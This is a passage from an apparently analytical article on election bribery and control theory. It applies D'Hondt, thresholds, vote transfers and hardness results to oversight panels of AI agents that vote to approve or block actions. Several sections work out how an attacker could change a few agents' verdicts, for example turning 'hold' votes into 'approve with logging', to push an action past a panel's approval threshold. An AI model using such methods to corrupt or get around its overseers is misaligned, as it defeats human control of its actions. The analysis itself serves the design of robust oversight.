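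Majority voting over generated answers also differs from the election model in that each answer is both an option and a vote for that option. An attacker who adds answers to the pool therefore adds voters as well as parties. In the model, voter control is an easier problem than party control, and generating another answer takes little compute.

In Ji and colleagues' answer pools, majority voting picked the right answer 63.8% of the time. Combining the vote counts with a language model's ranking of the answers raised this to about 71%, mainly by recovering correct answers that had lost to a more popular error. The ranking was least reliable on questions that the model that generated the answers rarely got right. This pattern persisted when every pool contained two correct answers and six wrong ones, so it is not evidence that an attacker could confuse the ranking model by padding the pool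 with wrong answers.

### Agents that change their minds when the list changes

All the party-control results assume that changing the ballot does not alter each voter's preferences among the other options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this assumption on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls, mostly asking the model to sort customers' requests by intent. For each text, they took the right answer and the strongest wrong one, added a third option, and measured how the odds between the first two changed.

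Every kind of added option shifted the odds by more than the model's random variation. The odds typically shifted by a factor of about 1.2 for an unrelated option, up to 1.7 for a paraphrase of the wrong answer, and about 2.7 when the list had 255 options. On one set of banking questions, adding a paraphrase changed the model's top choice 15% of the time, and adding an unrelated or merely similar option changed it 5 or 6% of the time.

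Shifts like these could break immunity even without a threshold. In the experiment, the paraphrase took about a third of the combined probability of the two wrong options, while the right answer kept almost all of its own. Suppose an agent on a panel gives "reject" 52% and "approve" 48%, and votes for the option with the highest probability. If the chair adds "decline" and it takes a third of the probability of "reject", the agent gives "approve" 48%, "reject" about 35% and "decline" about 17%. It now votes to approve, so the coalition has gained a vote from the addition of an opposing option. The immunity theorem rules this out for voters with fixed rankings.

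How far this applies depends on how the agents work. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small model that scores each option separately, and its odds hardly moved. A language model that read all the options in its prompt was much less stable than Jev, and its odds typically shifted by a factor of two to three. Most panels of language models probably work more like this second design. A chair could not predict the effect of a new verdict on such a panel from the agents' earlier rankings alone, and would have to test the agents on the new list.

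A designer can avoid the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. With Jev, this removed almost all of the effect, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Guan and Du found a similar loss of accuracy with panels. Comparing candidates in pairs gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, ahead of having the verifiers approve or reject each candidate separately.

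## Whole seats, districts and transferred votes

A share of the active votes only approximates power, because a parliament has a whole number of seats, as would a standing council of AI agents. *How to tamper with a Parliament* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2025) studies bribery in elections that allocate whole seats. The briber wants to help or harm a single party instead of a coalition, and every vote costs the same to change.

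### From votes to seats

In one of the paper's examples, five parties compete for six seats, and the threshold is 100 votes. Party A has 1,104 votes, B has 363, C has 355, D has 178 and E has 52. E misses the threshold, which leaves 2,000 active votes.

The D'Hondt method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the highest resulting numbers. The six highest are in bold.

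| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | Votes ÷ 2 | Votes ÷ 3 | Votes ÷ 4 | Votes ÷ 5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1,104** | **552** | **368** | **276** | 220.8 | 4 |
| B | **363** | 181.5 | 121 | 90.8 | 72.6 | 1 |
| C | **355** | 177.5 | 118.3 | 88.8 | 71 | 1 |
| D | 178 | 89 | 59.3 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 0 |

The largest-remainder method starts from each party's exact share of the six seats, which is 3.31 for A, 1.09 for B, 1.07 for C and 0.53 for D. Each party gets the whole part of its share, and the one seat left over goes to D, which has the largest remainder.

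A therefore has four seats under D'Hondt and three under largest remainders, with 55% of the active votes in both cases. On a council of six that decides by majority, A could approve actions on its own under D'Hondt but not under largest remainders.

One of Barr and colleagues' models allocates seats in proportion to Borda points. Bredereck and colleagues think nobody would use this method, because a party that every voter ranks first could still get few seats. On the panel of 20 agents, even a unanimous first choice would get only half of the points and miss the 60% target.

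### The cheapest bribe in one district

Suppose a briber wants D to win a seat under D'Hondt, with ties going to the party listed first. Moving 79 votes from A to D is enough, because D then has 257 votes and A's fourth quotient falls to 256.25. The briber would need to move 89 votes if they all came from C, or 93 if they all came from B. Taking E's wasted votes first and the rest from C would require 99.

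Bredereck and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the cheapest bribe in polynomial time. Because all votes cost the same, giving a bought vote to the favourite always helps it at least as much as giving the vote to any other party. The number of votes the briber changes, K, therefore determines the favourite's final total, which in turn determines the number with which it competes for the seat it needs. How many seats a rival wins ahead of that number depends only on the rival's own votes, so the algorithm can calculate separately for each rival what it costs to reduce those seats.

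With K = 79, D competes for its first seat with the number 257. The other parties win six seats ahead of it, and D would get a seat only if they won five or fewer.

| Rival | Seats won ahead of D | Votes it must lose to win one fewer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 77 |
| B | 1 | 107 |
| C | 1 | 99 |

Freeing a seat takes at least 77 votes, which is within the 79 available. With K = 78, D would compete with 256 and A would have to lose 81 votes, so the bribe would fail. When the favourite needs several rivals to lose seats, a dynamic program much like the one for coalition bribery combines the numbers of votes each rival must lose. A rival that falls below the threshold counts as having no seats.

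The largest-remainder method needs one more step, because excluding a party changes every other party's exact share. The algorithm first searches for a bribe that excludes no party, then for one that excludes the smallest party, and so on.

If some changes of vote cost more than others, giving every bought vote to the favourite is no longer always best. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with two seats, in which the favourite has seven votes, a rival has four and a small party has two. The favourite and the rival win one seat each. If one voter moves from the rival to the small party, both have three votes, and the favourite's second number, 3.5, is now high enough to win it both seats without gaining a vote. A briber who could afford that switch, but not a switch to the favourite, would miss it by considering only votes for the favourite. Bredereck and colleagues conjecture that bribery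 is harder to solve under such prices.

### Six national elections

A fast algorithm matters less if a briber can do nearly as well without it. Bredereck and colleagues tested whether a briber can, using the results of six national elections held under D'Hondt. Austria (2019), Israel (2022) and the Netherlands (2023) each award seats in a single nationwide district. Poland (2023) has 41 districts, Portugal (2024) has 22 and Argentina (2021) has 24.

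For each party, they calculated the minimum number of votes it would need to take from others to win one more seat. They compared this minimum with the number needed under three simple strategies: taking votes from all rivals in proportion to their size, from the weakest rival first, or from the strongest rival first. The table shows the strategies that needed the fewest and the most votes, as multiples of the minimum.

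| Election | All parties, cheapest | All parties, most expensive | Strongest party, cheapest | Strongest party, most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Israel | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 5.02 |
| Netherlands | 1.18 | 1.23 | 4.99 | 6.55 |
| Poland | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 3.19 |
| Portugal | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Argentina | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The figures for all parties compare average costs, so parties that need many votes affect them most. These are often small parties that first have to reach the threshold, and for them it hardly matters where the votes come from. That probably explains why the simple strategies look so good in Austria and Israel.

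The value of planning is clearer for the strongest party, but the simple rule of taking votes from the strongest rival was still optimal in every country except the Netherlands. Following that rule there, the Party for Freedom would have needed 6.46 times as many votes as the optimum. *Strategic Campaign Management in Apportionment Elections* (2020), an earlier paper by five of the same researchers, ignored thresholds and found that simple strategies in Austria and Poland often cost 1.5 to 3 times the optimum, and in some cases up to 12 times.

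Simple strategies do worse in Israel when the aim is to take a seat away from a party. They cost about twice the optimum on average, and between 4.3 and 5.6 times the optimum against Likud, the strongest party.

A second experiment measured how much a threshold can magnify a small bribe. The briber could change 0.25% of the votes, about 12,000 in Israel, to gain as many extra seats as possible for the strongest party. Bredereck and colleagues repeated the calculation while gradually raising the threshold. At most thresholds the briber gained no more than about one seat. At a few, the same number of votes gained 3.3% of all seats in the Netherlands, 4.4% in Austria and 12.5% in Israel, which is 15 of the 120 seats in parliament.

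These peaks occur where a party is just above the threshold, so that a small loss excludes it and frees all its seats. Austria, for example, has peaks at 1.87% and 8.10%, the vote shares of two parties. When the briber aims to harm the strongest party, the peaks occur where another party is just below the threshold and the briber can lift it over.

Most of the thresholds in this experiment are hypothetical, since Austria's real one is 4%. Laußmann, Rothe and Seeger (2024), in *Apportionment with Thresholds*, ran the same experiment on elections in Greece, Israel and Bulgaria and found similar peaks. A party can also end up very close to a real threshold, as in the Bulgarian election of 2023, where one party had 4.1% of the vote and the threshold was 4%.

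### Many districts and sub-panels

In a country with several districts, each district awards its own seats, and a party's total is the sum of its seats across districts. A briber who wants a party to reach a certain total still has an easy problem. An algorithm can work out what each possible number of seats would cost in each district, and then find the cheapest combination that reaches the total.

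Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the party has to win more seats than any other party. The briber then also has to make particular rivals lose seats, and the rivals it can weaken differ from district to district.

The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing k people in a network so that every friendship involves at least one of them. It uses networks where everyone has exactly three friends. Suppose Kim, Lea and Max are each friends with Rob, Sue and Tom, and there are no other friendships. The reduction turns each of the six people into a district and each of the nine friendships into a rival party. The Kim–Rob party, for example, competes in Kim's district and in Rob's.

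Each district has three seats. The favourite has seven votes, while three rival parties and ten small local parties have ten votes each. Ties go to the favourite first, then to the rivals, then to the local parties, so at first the rivals win all three seats. If the briber moves one vote from each rival to the favourite, the favourite has ten votes and each rival has nine. The favourite and two local parties then win one seat each, and the rivals win none.

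In other districts, where the briber's budget is too small to change the result, each rival wins one more seat and another party wins two. Each rival therefore starts with three seats. The briber can change nine votes, enough to win three seats for the favourite. The favourite needs all three to beat the party with two, and every rival must lose at least one seat.

| Districts in which the briber changes three votes | Favourite's seats | Rivals that still have three seats |
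|---|---|---|
| Kim, Lea, Max | 3 | None |
| Rob, Sue, Tom | 3 | None |
| Kim, Lea, Rob | 3 | Max–Sue, Max–Tom |

Each of the three plans uses nine votes and wins three seats, but the last leaves the favourite tied with two rivals. The bribe succeeds if and only if every friendship includes at least one of the chosen people. Bredereck and colleagues also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of districts.

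(They state that preventing a party from winning the most seats over many districts is NP-hard too. In the election they construct for D'Hondt, however, one particular rival overtakes that party by winning a seat in any k districts, whether or not the k people cover every friendship. The proof therefore does not establish the result.)

An oversight panel split into sub-panels resembles a country with districts. Approval would usually require winning in enough sub-panels, so an attacker probably faces the easy problem of reaching a total, not the hard one. On a panel of 20 agents, even the hard problem would be small enough to search.

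The number of districts also affects how many votes a briber needs. Bredereck and colleagues merged randomly chosen districts and recalculated the minimum number of votes, averaging over three random mergers for each number of districts. The briber wanted either to give a large party a majority of the seats or to take away half of its seats. The table gives the number of votes needed per seat as a multiple of the number needed with the original districts.

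| Country | Number of districts | Cost per seat gained | Cost per seat taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 21 instead of 41 | 2.37 | 4.21 |
| Poland | 11 instead of 41 | 3.61 | 5.87 |
| Portugal | 12 instead of 22 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Portugal | 7 instead of 22 | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Argentina | 14 instead of 24 | 1.96 | 2.81 |
| Argentina | 9 instead of 24 | 2.79 | 3.34 |

The cost rose at every step in all three countries, though three mergers are not many. The cost probably rose because merging districts leaves the briber fewer close contests to choose from. Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because Portugal has none.

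For the same reason, splitting a panel can reduce the number of votes an attacker has to change. Suppose 25 agents would all vote to reject an action. If a simple majority decides, the attacker has to change 13 votes. If the agents form five sub-panels of five, and the action goes ahead when three sub-panels approve it, the attacker has to change only nine votes, three in each of three sub-panels.

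The attacker has to know the sub-panels in advance to do this. If the organiser draws them at random after the attacker has corrupted nine agents, those agents land three each in three sub-panels only about 0.5% of the time. Sub-panels can also help if an attack can reach only one of them, for instance because each sees different evidence. The election results do not cover that advantage, because a briber in the model can buy votes anywhere.

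### A second chance for discarded votes

Laußmann and colleagues proposed a change to the threshold rule that would make even a single district hard to bribe. In their second-chance mode, a vote for a party that misses the threshold moves to the party the voter ranks highest among those that reached it. Only first choices count towards the threshold, so transferred votes cannot help a party reach it. In the example with six seats, E's 52 voters all rank B second, so B rises from 363 votes to 415, but the seats stay the same under both D'Hondt and largest remainders.

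*Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) studies the same rule under the name "direct winners only". The main reason it gives for transferring votes is to waste fewer of them. In Turkey's 2002 election, which had a 10% threshold, 46% of the votes were lost, and a party with 34% of the vote won almost two thirds of the seats. Proposals to introduce transfers in three German states between 2013 and 2015 failed.

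Transfers remove a common reason for insincere voting. Under the ordinary rule, someone whose favourite party has no chance can do better by voting for a larger one, but with transfers the vote goes to the larger party anyway. Delemazure and colleagues also show that transfers cannot stop supporters of a large party from voting for a small partner to lift it over the threshold. Transfers might even make this more tempting, because a voter who ranks the small partner first and the large party second loses nothing if the partner still falls short, since the vote then goes to the large party.

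A panel could use the same rule to reassign discarded verdicts. On the panel of 20 agents, the two votes for "approve with logging" would move to "approve", and the coalition would start with 10 of 20 votes instead of 8 of 18. But the smallest attack that succeeds under the ordinary rule would still work. If the attacker changes one "hold" vote to "approve with logging", only two "hold" votes remain, and both transfer to "approve with logging", the second choice on those ballots. The coalition then has 13 of 20 votes, or 65%, compared with 61% without transfers.

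### Why transfers make bribery hard

When votes can transfer, a briber can defeat a strong party by helping small parties that would otherwise pass their votes on to it. Bredereck and colleagues use this to prove that bribery in a single district is NP-hard. The result holds for any seat-allocation method that never gives a party more seats than the party with the most votes, including D'Hondt and largest remainders.

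The proof is a reduction from hitting set, the problem of choosing at most K elements so that every set in a list contains at least one chosen element. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sets are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, and K is 2. Choosing 1 and 3 hits every set, but choosing 1 and 2 misses {3,4}.

The reduction turns each element into a small party and adds two large parties, the favourite and its rival. There is one seat, the threshold is nine votes, and the briber can change two votes. A tie goes to the favourite.

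| Number of voters | Ballot, from the top |
|---|---|
| 18 | The favourite |
| 20 | The rival |
| 2 for each set | The set's two small parties in the order given, then the rival |
| 3 for each small party | That small party, then the favourite |
| 3 for each small party | That small party, then the rival |

Each small party has eight first-choice votes, one short of the threshold, so all their votes move to the large parties and the rival beats the favourite by 40 votes to 30. One extra vote keeps a small party in the race, and its supporters then stay with it. Equal numbers of them would have moved to the favourite and to the rival, so this doesn't change the gap between the two. The gap narrows because the voters who represent the sets support a party in their set instead of the rival if one reaches the threshold.

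The table shows what happens when the briber takes two votes from the rival and gives them to different parties.

| New votes of the two bribed voters | Favourite | Rival | Sets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 and party 3 | 24 | 24 | None |
| Party 2 and party 4 | 24 | 24 | None |
| Party 1 and party 2 | 24 | 26 | 34 |
| Party 1 and the favourite | 28 | 31 | 23 and 34 |
| Both for the favourite | 32 | 38 | All four |

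The favourite wins only if the two small parties hit every set. In a larger election of this kind, finding a successful bribe means solving a large hitting-set problem. Buying votes directly for the favourite is easy to plan but would take five votes here instead of two. Without transfers, the favourite would start only two votes behind, and moving one vote from the rival would be enough.

This construction needs many small parties, each one vote short of the threshold, and a panel with four verdicts cannot include that many.

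### Control and the case for hardness

Bredereck and colleagues also report results on control, though they only sketch the proofs. Adding and deleting parties is hard with or without transfers. Adding and deleting voters is easy without transfers for D'Hondt and similar methods, but hard with transfers.

Both results about voters assume the threshold is a fixed number of votes. Barr and colleagues' method of trying each possible number of added voters would probably extend the easy result to percentage thresholds.

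Laußmann and colleagues count this hardness as a benefit of the second-chance mode. They point out that a campaign manager who can compute the best bribe may gain far more seats than the number of changed votes would suggest. They argue that a rule that makes this computation intractable protects the election and also represents people whose votes would otherwise be lost. However, worst-case hardness is weak evidence of safety, and the experiments on real elections all used the ordinary rule, so they do not show how much harder bribery would become with transfers.

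Bredereck and colleagues note that their algorithms need exact vote counts, which nobody has before an election, and they leave campaigns based on polls to future work. The simple strategies need much less information, so the experiments also give a rough idea of what a less informed briber could achieve. Missing information may be less of an obstacle on an AI panel, because an attacker with copies of the agents can test them in advance.

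After an election, officials may want to use the same calculation to find how few changed votes would have altered the result, so that they can decide whether to order an audit. Bredereck and colleagues acknowledge that hardness is a disadvantage for this purpose. An organisation that adopted transfers to make its panel harder to attack could also find it harder to measure how close each decision was.

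## Whether computational hardness protects a vote in practice

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out a fast algorithm that finds a successful attack in every election where one exists. But an attacker needs only one successful attack on one election. Hardness therefore protects a vote only if the election is large, attacks on elections of its kind are usually hard to compute, the attacker can't use a plan that costs slightly more than the minimum, and ordinary optimisation software fails to find an attack.

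*A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control* (Neveling, 2021) compares the protection that computational hardness gives an election to cryptography, which also relies on attackers needing too long to solve a problem. But cryptographic keys are drawn at random from a range in which almost every key is hard to break, while nobody chooses votes to make an election hard to rig. The signing keys on a panel's roster are therefore a far better obstacle to an attacker than the complexity of the panel's voting rule.

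### Small panels and short ballots

Neveling adds that an election must be large enough for hardness to protect it, and considers most systems of software agents large enough. Oversight panels rarely are. A panel of nine agents has 512 subsets and a panel of 20 has 1,048,576, so a chair deciding which agents to remove can try them all. A briber has more plans to consider, because each agent could end up with any of the available verdicts. The table shows how long a full search takes at a billion plans a second.

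| Agents | Every subset of the agents | Every assignment of four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1 millisecond | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 38 million years |
| 60 | 37 years | More than 10¹⁹ years |

Bribery is NP-hard when agents differ in both weight and price, but a full search still works, and less crude methods are available. If votes have equal weight, 40 agents can divide them among four verdicts in only 12,341 ways. An attacker who has only seconds between the request and the vote can also work out the plan before the request arrives.

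Weighted votes can make manipulation hard in theory even when there are few candidates. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) reports that, under most voting rules, manipulation by a group of weighted voters is NP-complete with only three or four candidates. One kind of knockout tournament is easy to manipulate with up to six candidates but hard with seven. This hardness still depends on a growing number of voters with different weights.

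When votes have equal weight and the ballot is short, a large electorate doesn't make bribery hard either. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) prove in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* that swap bribery is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for many single-winner rules, even if every voter has different prices. They write the problem as an integer program, a set of linear constraints to be solved in whole numbers. The program has many small blocks linked by only a few shared constraints, and the running time is exponential only in the size of a block. With m candidates and n voters, the algorithm takes 2^(O(m⁶ log m)) · n³ steps under Borda and similar rules. This bound is far too large to be practical, since m⁶ log₂ m is already 8,192 for four candidates, but it shows that adding voters contributes little to the difficulty.

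The flow network that solves swap bribery without a threshold also gives a much faster method for a coalition with a threshold. The briber guesses which parties will reach the threshold of T votes. In the network, each of those parties must receive at least T votes, and every other party can receive at most T − 1. Standard flow algorithms can handle such minimums, so checking one guess takes polynomial time. There are 1,024 possible guesses with 10 parties and about a million with 20, so swap and shift bribery with a threshold are hard only when the ballot lists many parties.

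### How often manipulation is easy

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) show, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, that a voting rule can't make manipulation hard in, say, 99% of elections if it behaves normally in most of the elections that a group of voters could manipulate. Even a rule that did reach 99% would leave a panel that ruled on 10,000 actions a day with 100 votes that were easy to manipulate.

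The algorithm takes the votes of everyone except the manipulators as given. It fills in the manipulators' ballots arbitrarily and records the winner, c₁. Then, for each other candidate c₂, it has all the manipulators rank c₂ first and c₁ last, and checks whether the winner changes. In the earlier nine-voter election, the ninth voter's honest ballot elects A, but a ballot with B first and A last elects B, so the algorithm finds the insincere ballot at once.

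The algorithm always succeeds if the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win and the rule is "weakly monotone" in that election. Weak monotonicity means that if the manipulators can make c₂ win at all, ranking c₂ first and c₁ last never elects c₁. Most common rules meet this condition in every election. Conitzer and Sandholm also expect the two-candidate condition to hold, because near-ties between two candidates are unusual in large elections and near-ties among three are much more unusual.

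The experiments generated 1,000 manipulable elections at a time. The main experiment had three candidates and one manipulator, and the other voters' rankings were noisy copies of a correct one. As the number of voters grew to 400, the share of elections that met both conditions approached 100% under every common rule tested. With random votes, it still rose above 70%. The share was lower when there were five manipulators in a small electorate, since a group that large can often make any candidate win. That case resembles an oversight panel, but the attacker there can try every combination of ballots.

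Separate research examines how often a voter benefits from a random lie. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) extend a 2008 result by Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan. They prove that, with three candidates, a random voter who submits a random ballot gains with a probability that shrinks only slowly as the electorate grows. The exceptions are rules close to a dictatorship and rules under which only two candidates can realistically win. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) prove a similar result for four or more candidates, provided that the rule treats all candidates alike.

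Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, remove that last condition. This matters for panels, because a rule that demands 60% support for approval does not treat all verdicts alike. Suppose there are n voters and k candidates, and turning the rule into one that nobody can manipulate would mean changing its result in at least a share ε of all possible elections. Mossel and Rácz prove that a voter can then profit from lying in at least this share of elections:

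ε¹⁵ ÷ (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶)

The bound falls only polynomially as the election grows, so manipulable elections cannot become exponentially rare. But for a panel of 20 agents and four verdicts, the bound is less than 10⁻²²⁶. Twenty agents can submit about 4 × 10²⁷ different sets of rankings, so the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees at least one manipulable election, gives a much stronger bound. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise their bound. They also point out that easy random manipulation has no computational significance with three candidates, because a voter can try all six ballots; with four verdicts, there are 24 ballots to try.

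These theorems assume that every voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random. Faliszewski and Procaccia explain that, under similar assumptions, the size of a manipulating group usually determines whether it can win. A group much larger than the square root of the number of voters can almost always win with a simple plan, and a much smaller one almost never can. With 10,000 voters, the dividing line is around 100 manipulators. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Toby Walsh studied groups near this line under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate. As the group grew, the probability that it could win rose smoothly from almost zero to almost one.

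### From manipulation to bribery and control

The discussion so far concerns manipulation, in which voters misreport their own preferences. Manipulation is a special case of bribery in which the manipulators' votes are almost free and every other vote costs more than the budget. A proof that manipulation is hard therefore also applies to bribery with a price per voter. A fast algorithm for manipulation does not carry over to bribery, because a briber must also choose whom to pay.

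The frequency theorems apply only partly here. Whenever one voter can change the winner by lying, a briber can do the same by buying that vote, but the new winner may not be the one the briber wants. The theorems don't apply to control, where the chair changes no ballots, or to a coalition's share of the seats.

Simple strategies often came close to the optimum in real national elections, which is the best evidence on typical cases for parliamentary elections. The elections used in the hardness proofs are also unusual. In the exact-cover proof for shift bribery, every voter initially supports the same opposition party and no coalition party has any votes. By contrast, if a coalition party is already safely above the threshold, a briber can give it more votes without wasting any.

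### Plans that cost slightly more than the minimum

Manipulation by a group is NP-hard under the Borda count, but Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a simple algorithm that needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. If three manipulators could succeed, the algorithm may not find the ballots they need, but it will find successful ballots for four. The hardness result therefore protects the election only against groups of exactly the minimum size. Knop and colleagues mention a method for shift bribery with one favoured candidate that gets as close to the optimum as the briber likes. It works only for some kinds of prices, and its running time grows quickly with the accuracy required and the number of candidates.

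Coalition-shift bribery with a threshold allows no such shortcut in the worst case. In the example with eight element voters, an exact cover cost at most $24, and 24 filler parties made every other route too expensive. With 24,000 fillers, every other route would cost more than $24,000. A method that always found a bribe within 1,000 times the lowest price would therefore reveal whether an exact cover exists. The same construction works for any fixed factor and for larger elections, so no fast method can guarantee a bribe within a fixed factor of the lowest price unless P = NP.

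*Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, revised in August 2026, studies which hard control problems have fast methods that are guaranteed to come within some factor of the optimum. Under approval voting, where voters can support as many candidates as they like, a chair can quickly find a set of voters to add or delete that is larger than the minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under plurality, no fast method can guarantee any bound when the chair adds candidates. When the chair deletes candidates to make a favourite win, the chair can always succeed, though crudely, by deleting all the others.

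For a coalition without a threshold, adding parties is much easier to approximate. The chair wants a few parties that together win as many opposition voters as possible, and can repeatedly add the party that wins the most remaining voters. A classic result on covering problems guarantees that k such additions gain at least 63% as many votes as the best k would. In the earlier network of five people, Ada's party wins four of the five voters the chair needs and Dev's party wins the last, so this method finds the smallest possible plan. A threshold removes the guarantee, because the new parties may split the coalition's votes and fall below it.

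Deleting opposition parties is harder to approximate than adding parties, although there is stronger evidence that adding parties is hard to solve exactly. To delete parties, the chair has to find enough voters whose lists of opposition parties ranked above the coalition overlap as much as possible. This is the "minimum k-union" problem, which *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* uses in its proof about plurality. Under an unproved conjecture about random networks, no fast method can guarantee an excess factor that grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of voters. The fourth root is about 32 for a million voters and about two for 20.

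### Experiments with solvers

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2012) ran the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. They generated some elections with completely random votes and others in which voters leaned towards one of two mainstream opinions. Their algorithms often solved the problems in practice, but how often depended on the voting rule, the type of control and how the votes were generated.

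Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, took real rankings from PrefLib, a library of data from sources such as city elections, skating championships and web searches. For each of 627 elections, they used a standard commercial solver to find the fewest candidates to delete so that the first candidate on the list would win. Under plurality, the solver found the optimum every time on a desktop computer, taking less than a second for 613 elections and just over five minutes for the slowest.

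The solver was slower on Bucklin voting, which counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until a candidate has a majority. It still found every optimum, but one election took about eight and a half hours.

The plurality experiment closely matches deleting opposition parties, since in both cases votes move to the next choice on the ballot. Most of the elections were small, and none combined hundreds of candidates with thousands of voters. Those with at least 100 candidates typically had only four or five voters, so they resemble a small panel choosing from a long list of plans. The solver took at most 2.2 seconds on each of these elections.

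### The case for worst-case results

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues for establishing NP-hardness before studying typical elections, because there is no point in asking how often a problem in P is hard. In a parliamentary election, the problems of buying whole votes and of adding or deleting voters are in P, so no study of typical cases could show that hardness protects against these attacks. The paper also objects that results about how often a problem is hard depend on particular distributions of votes and on unproved assumptions.

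The paper also argues that NP-hardness is a barrier partly because software agents have "neither human intuition nor the computational ability to solve NP-hard problems". Two years later, Faliszewski, who co-wrote that paper, wrote with Procaccia that software agents have "all the patience and computing power necessary" to analyse elections. The earlier argument is weaker today because an AI agent can write an integer program and run a solver without help.

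Faliszewski and Procaccia conclude that all the evidence so far suggests no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that the question remains open because real votes are far from random. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh 2011) surveys the evidence on both sides. Conitzer and Sandholm call hardness a "leaky barrier" that is presumably better than nothing. That seems fair for a large election with many parties, but hardness offers almost no protection on a panel of 20 agents with four verdicts.

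### Knowing the votes and changing them

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists three ways to make manipulation difficult: computational hardness, missing information and randomness. Most hardness proofs assume that the attacker knows every vote. Faliszewski and Procaccia explain that researchers assume this because it favours the attacker, so a problem that is hard with full information should be at least as hard without it. They caution that an attacker with less information may also accept a more modest result.

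The smallest attack on the panel of 20 changes one "hold" vote to "approve with logging" and raises the coalition's share to 61%, but it can fail if the attacker's information is incomplete. The table shows the coalition's share after the attack if the attacker has misjudged one other agent. The share has to reach 60% for the attack to succeed.

| Verdict the attacker expected | Agent votes "approve" | Agent votes "approve with logging" | Agent votes "hold" | Agent votes "reject" |
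|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 61% | 61% | 50% | 56% |
| Approve with logging | 56% | 61% | 44% | 50% |
| Hold | 63% | 63% | 61% | 58% |
| Reject | 67% | 67% | 55% | 61% |

The attack fails after seven of the 12 possible mistakes, including one involving an agent that supports the coalition. If an agent expected to vote "approve with logging" votes "approve" instead, the logging verdict misses the threshold and its votes no longer count.

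No plan that changes only two votes works under every such mistake, but changing all three "hold" votes to "approve with logging" does. The coalition then has 13 votes, and each of its two verdicts would still meet the threshold after losing one supporter. Uncertainty about a single agent therefore triples the number of votes the attacker has to change, but the safer plan is no harder to work out.

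In theory, uncertainty can also make the computation itself harder. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved what they believed were the first hardness results for manipulators who are unsure of the other votes. *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (2015) pursues the same idea, since manipulation with full information is easy under several popular rules, including plurality. But on a small panel, an attacker who has tested copies of the agents can simulate every plan thousands of times. Keeping the agents' instructions and the evidence they see secret would make those simulations less reliable.

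The outcome of a vote can also change because several people manipulate at once. Faliszewski and Procaccia give an example with 209 voters and three options under the Borda count. Nearly everyone supports one of two leading options and ranks the third last. When the supporters of each leading option move the other to the bottom of their ballots, the third option wins, even though only seven voters rank it first. Each voter's manipulation would have made sense if everyone else had voted honestly.

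Randomness can remove the reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a rule that picks two options at random and lets the majority choose between them. No voter gains by misreporting a preference. But with four verdicts, one that beats each of the others head-to-head would win only half the time, because it would be in only half of the possible pairs. An outsider could also still pay for votes.

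A small panel's real protection is the difficulty of changing its members' verdicts. A plan that takes a millisecond to compute is useless if the attacker cannot make a "hold" agent vote for "approve with logging". Protecting only the three "hold" agents would not be enough, because the attacker could change two "reject" votes instead.

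## How many corrupted members a panel of models can withstand

A designer can find how many changed verdicts a panel's result can survive by running the briber's calculation on the panel's votes. If every vote has the same price, the cheapest successful bribe changes the smallest number of votes that can alter the result. That number is the margin of victory. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, notes that with a single winner, computing this margin is the same problem as "destructive" bribery, in which the briber only wants the current winner to lose. A panel that either blocks an action or allows it has only two possible results, so making one lose makes the other win.

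The margin also applies to votes that an attacker has already changed. Suppose a result has a margin of four and at most three of the votes are false. Replacing the false votes with the members' honest verdicts changes at most three votes, so the result stays the same. A result with a margin of k is therefore safe if at most k − 1 members are corrupted.

### Margins with and without a threshold

In a vote between "approve" and "reject", the margin is the number of votes an attacker must change to reverse the result. Suppose approval needs 11 votes out of 20. If eight agents approve, the attacker has to change three votes to get the action through. If 12 approve, the attacker has to change two to block it. In general, if approval takes q votes and a of the agents approve, the margin is q − a for a blocked action and a − q + 1 for an approved one.

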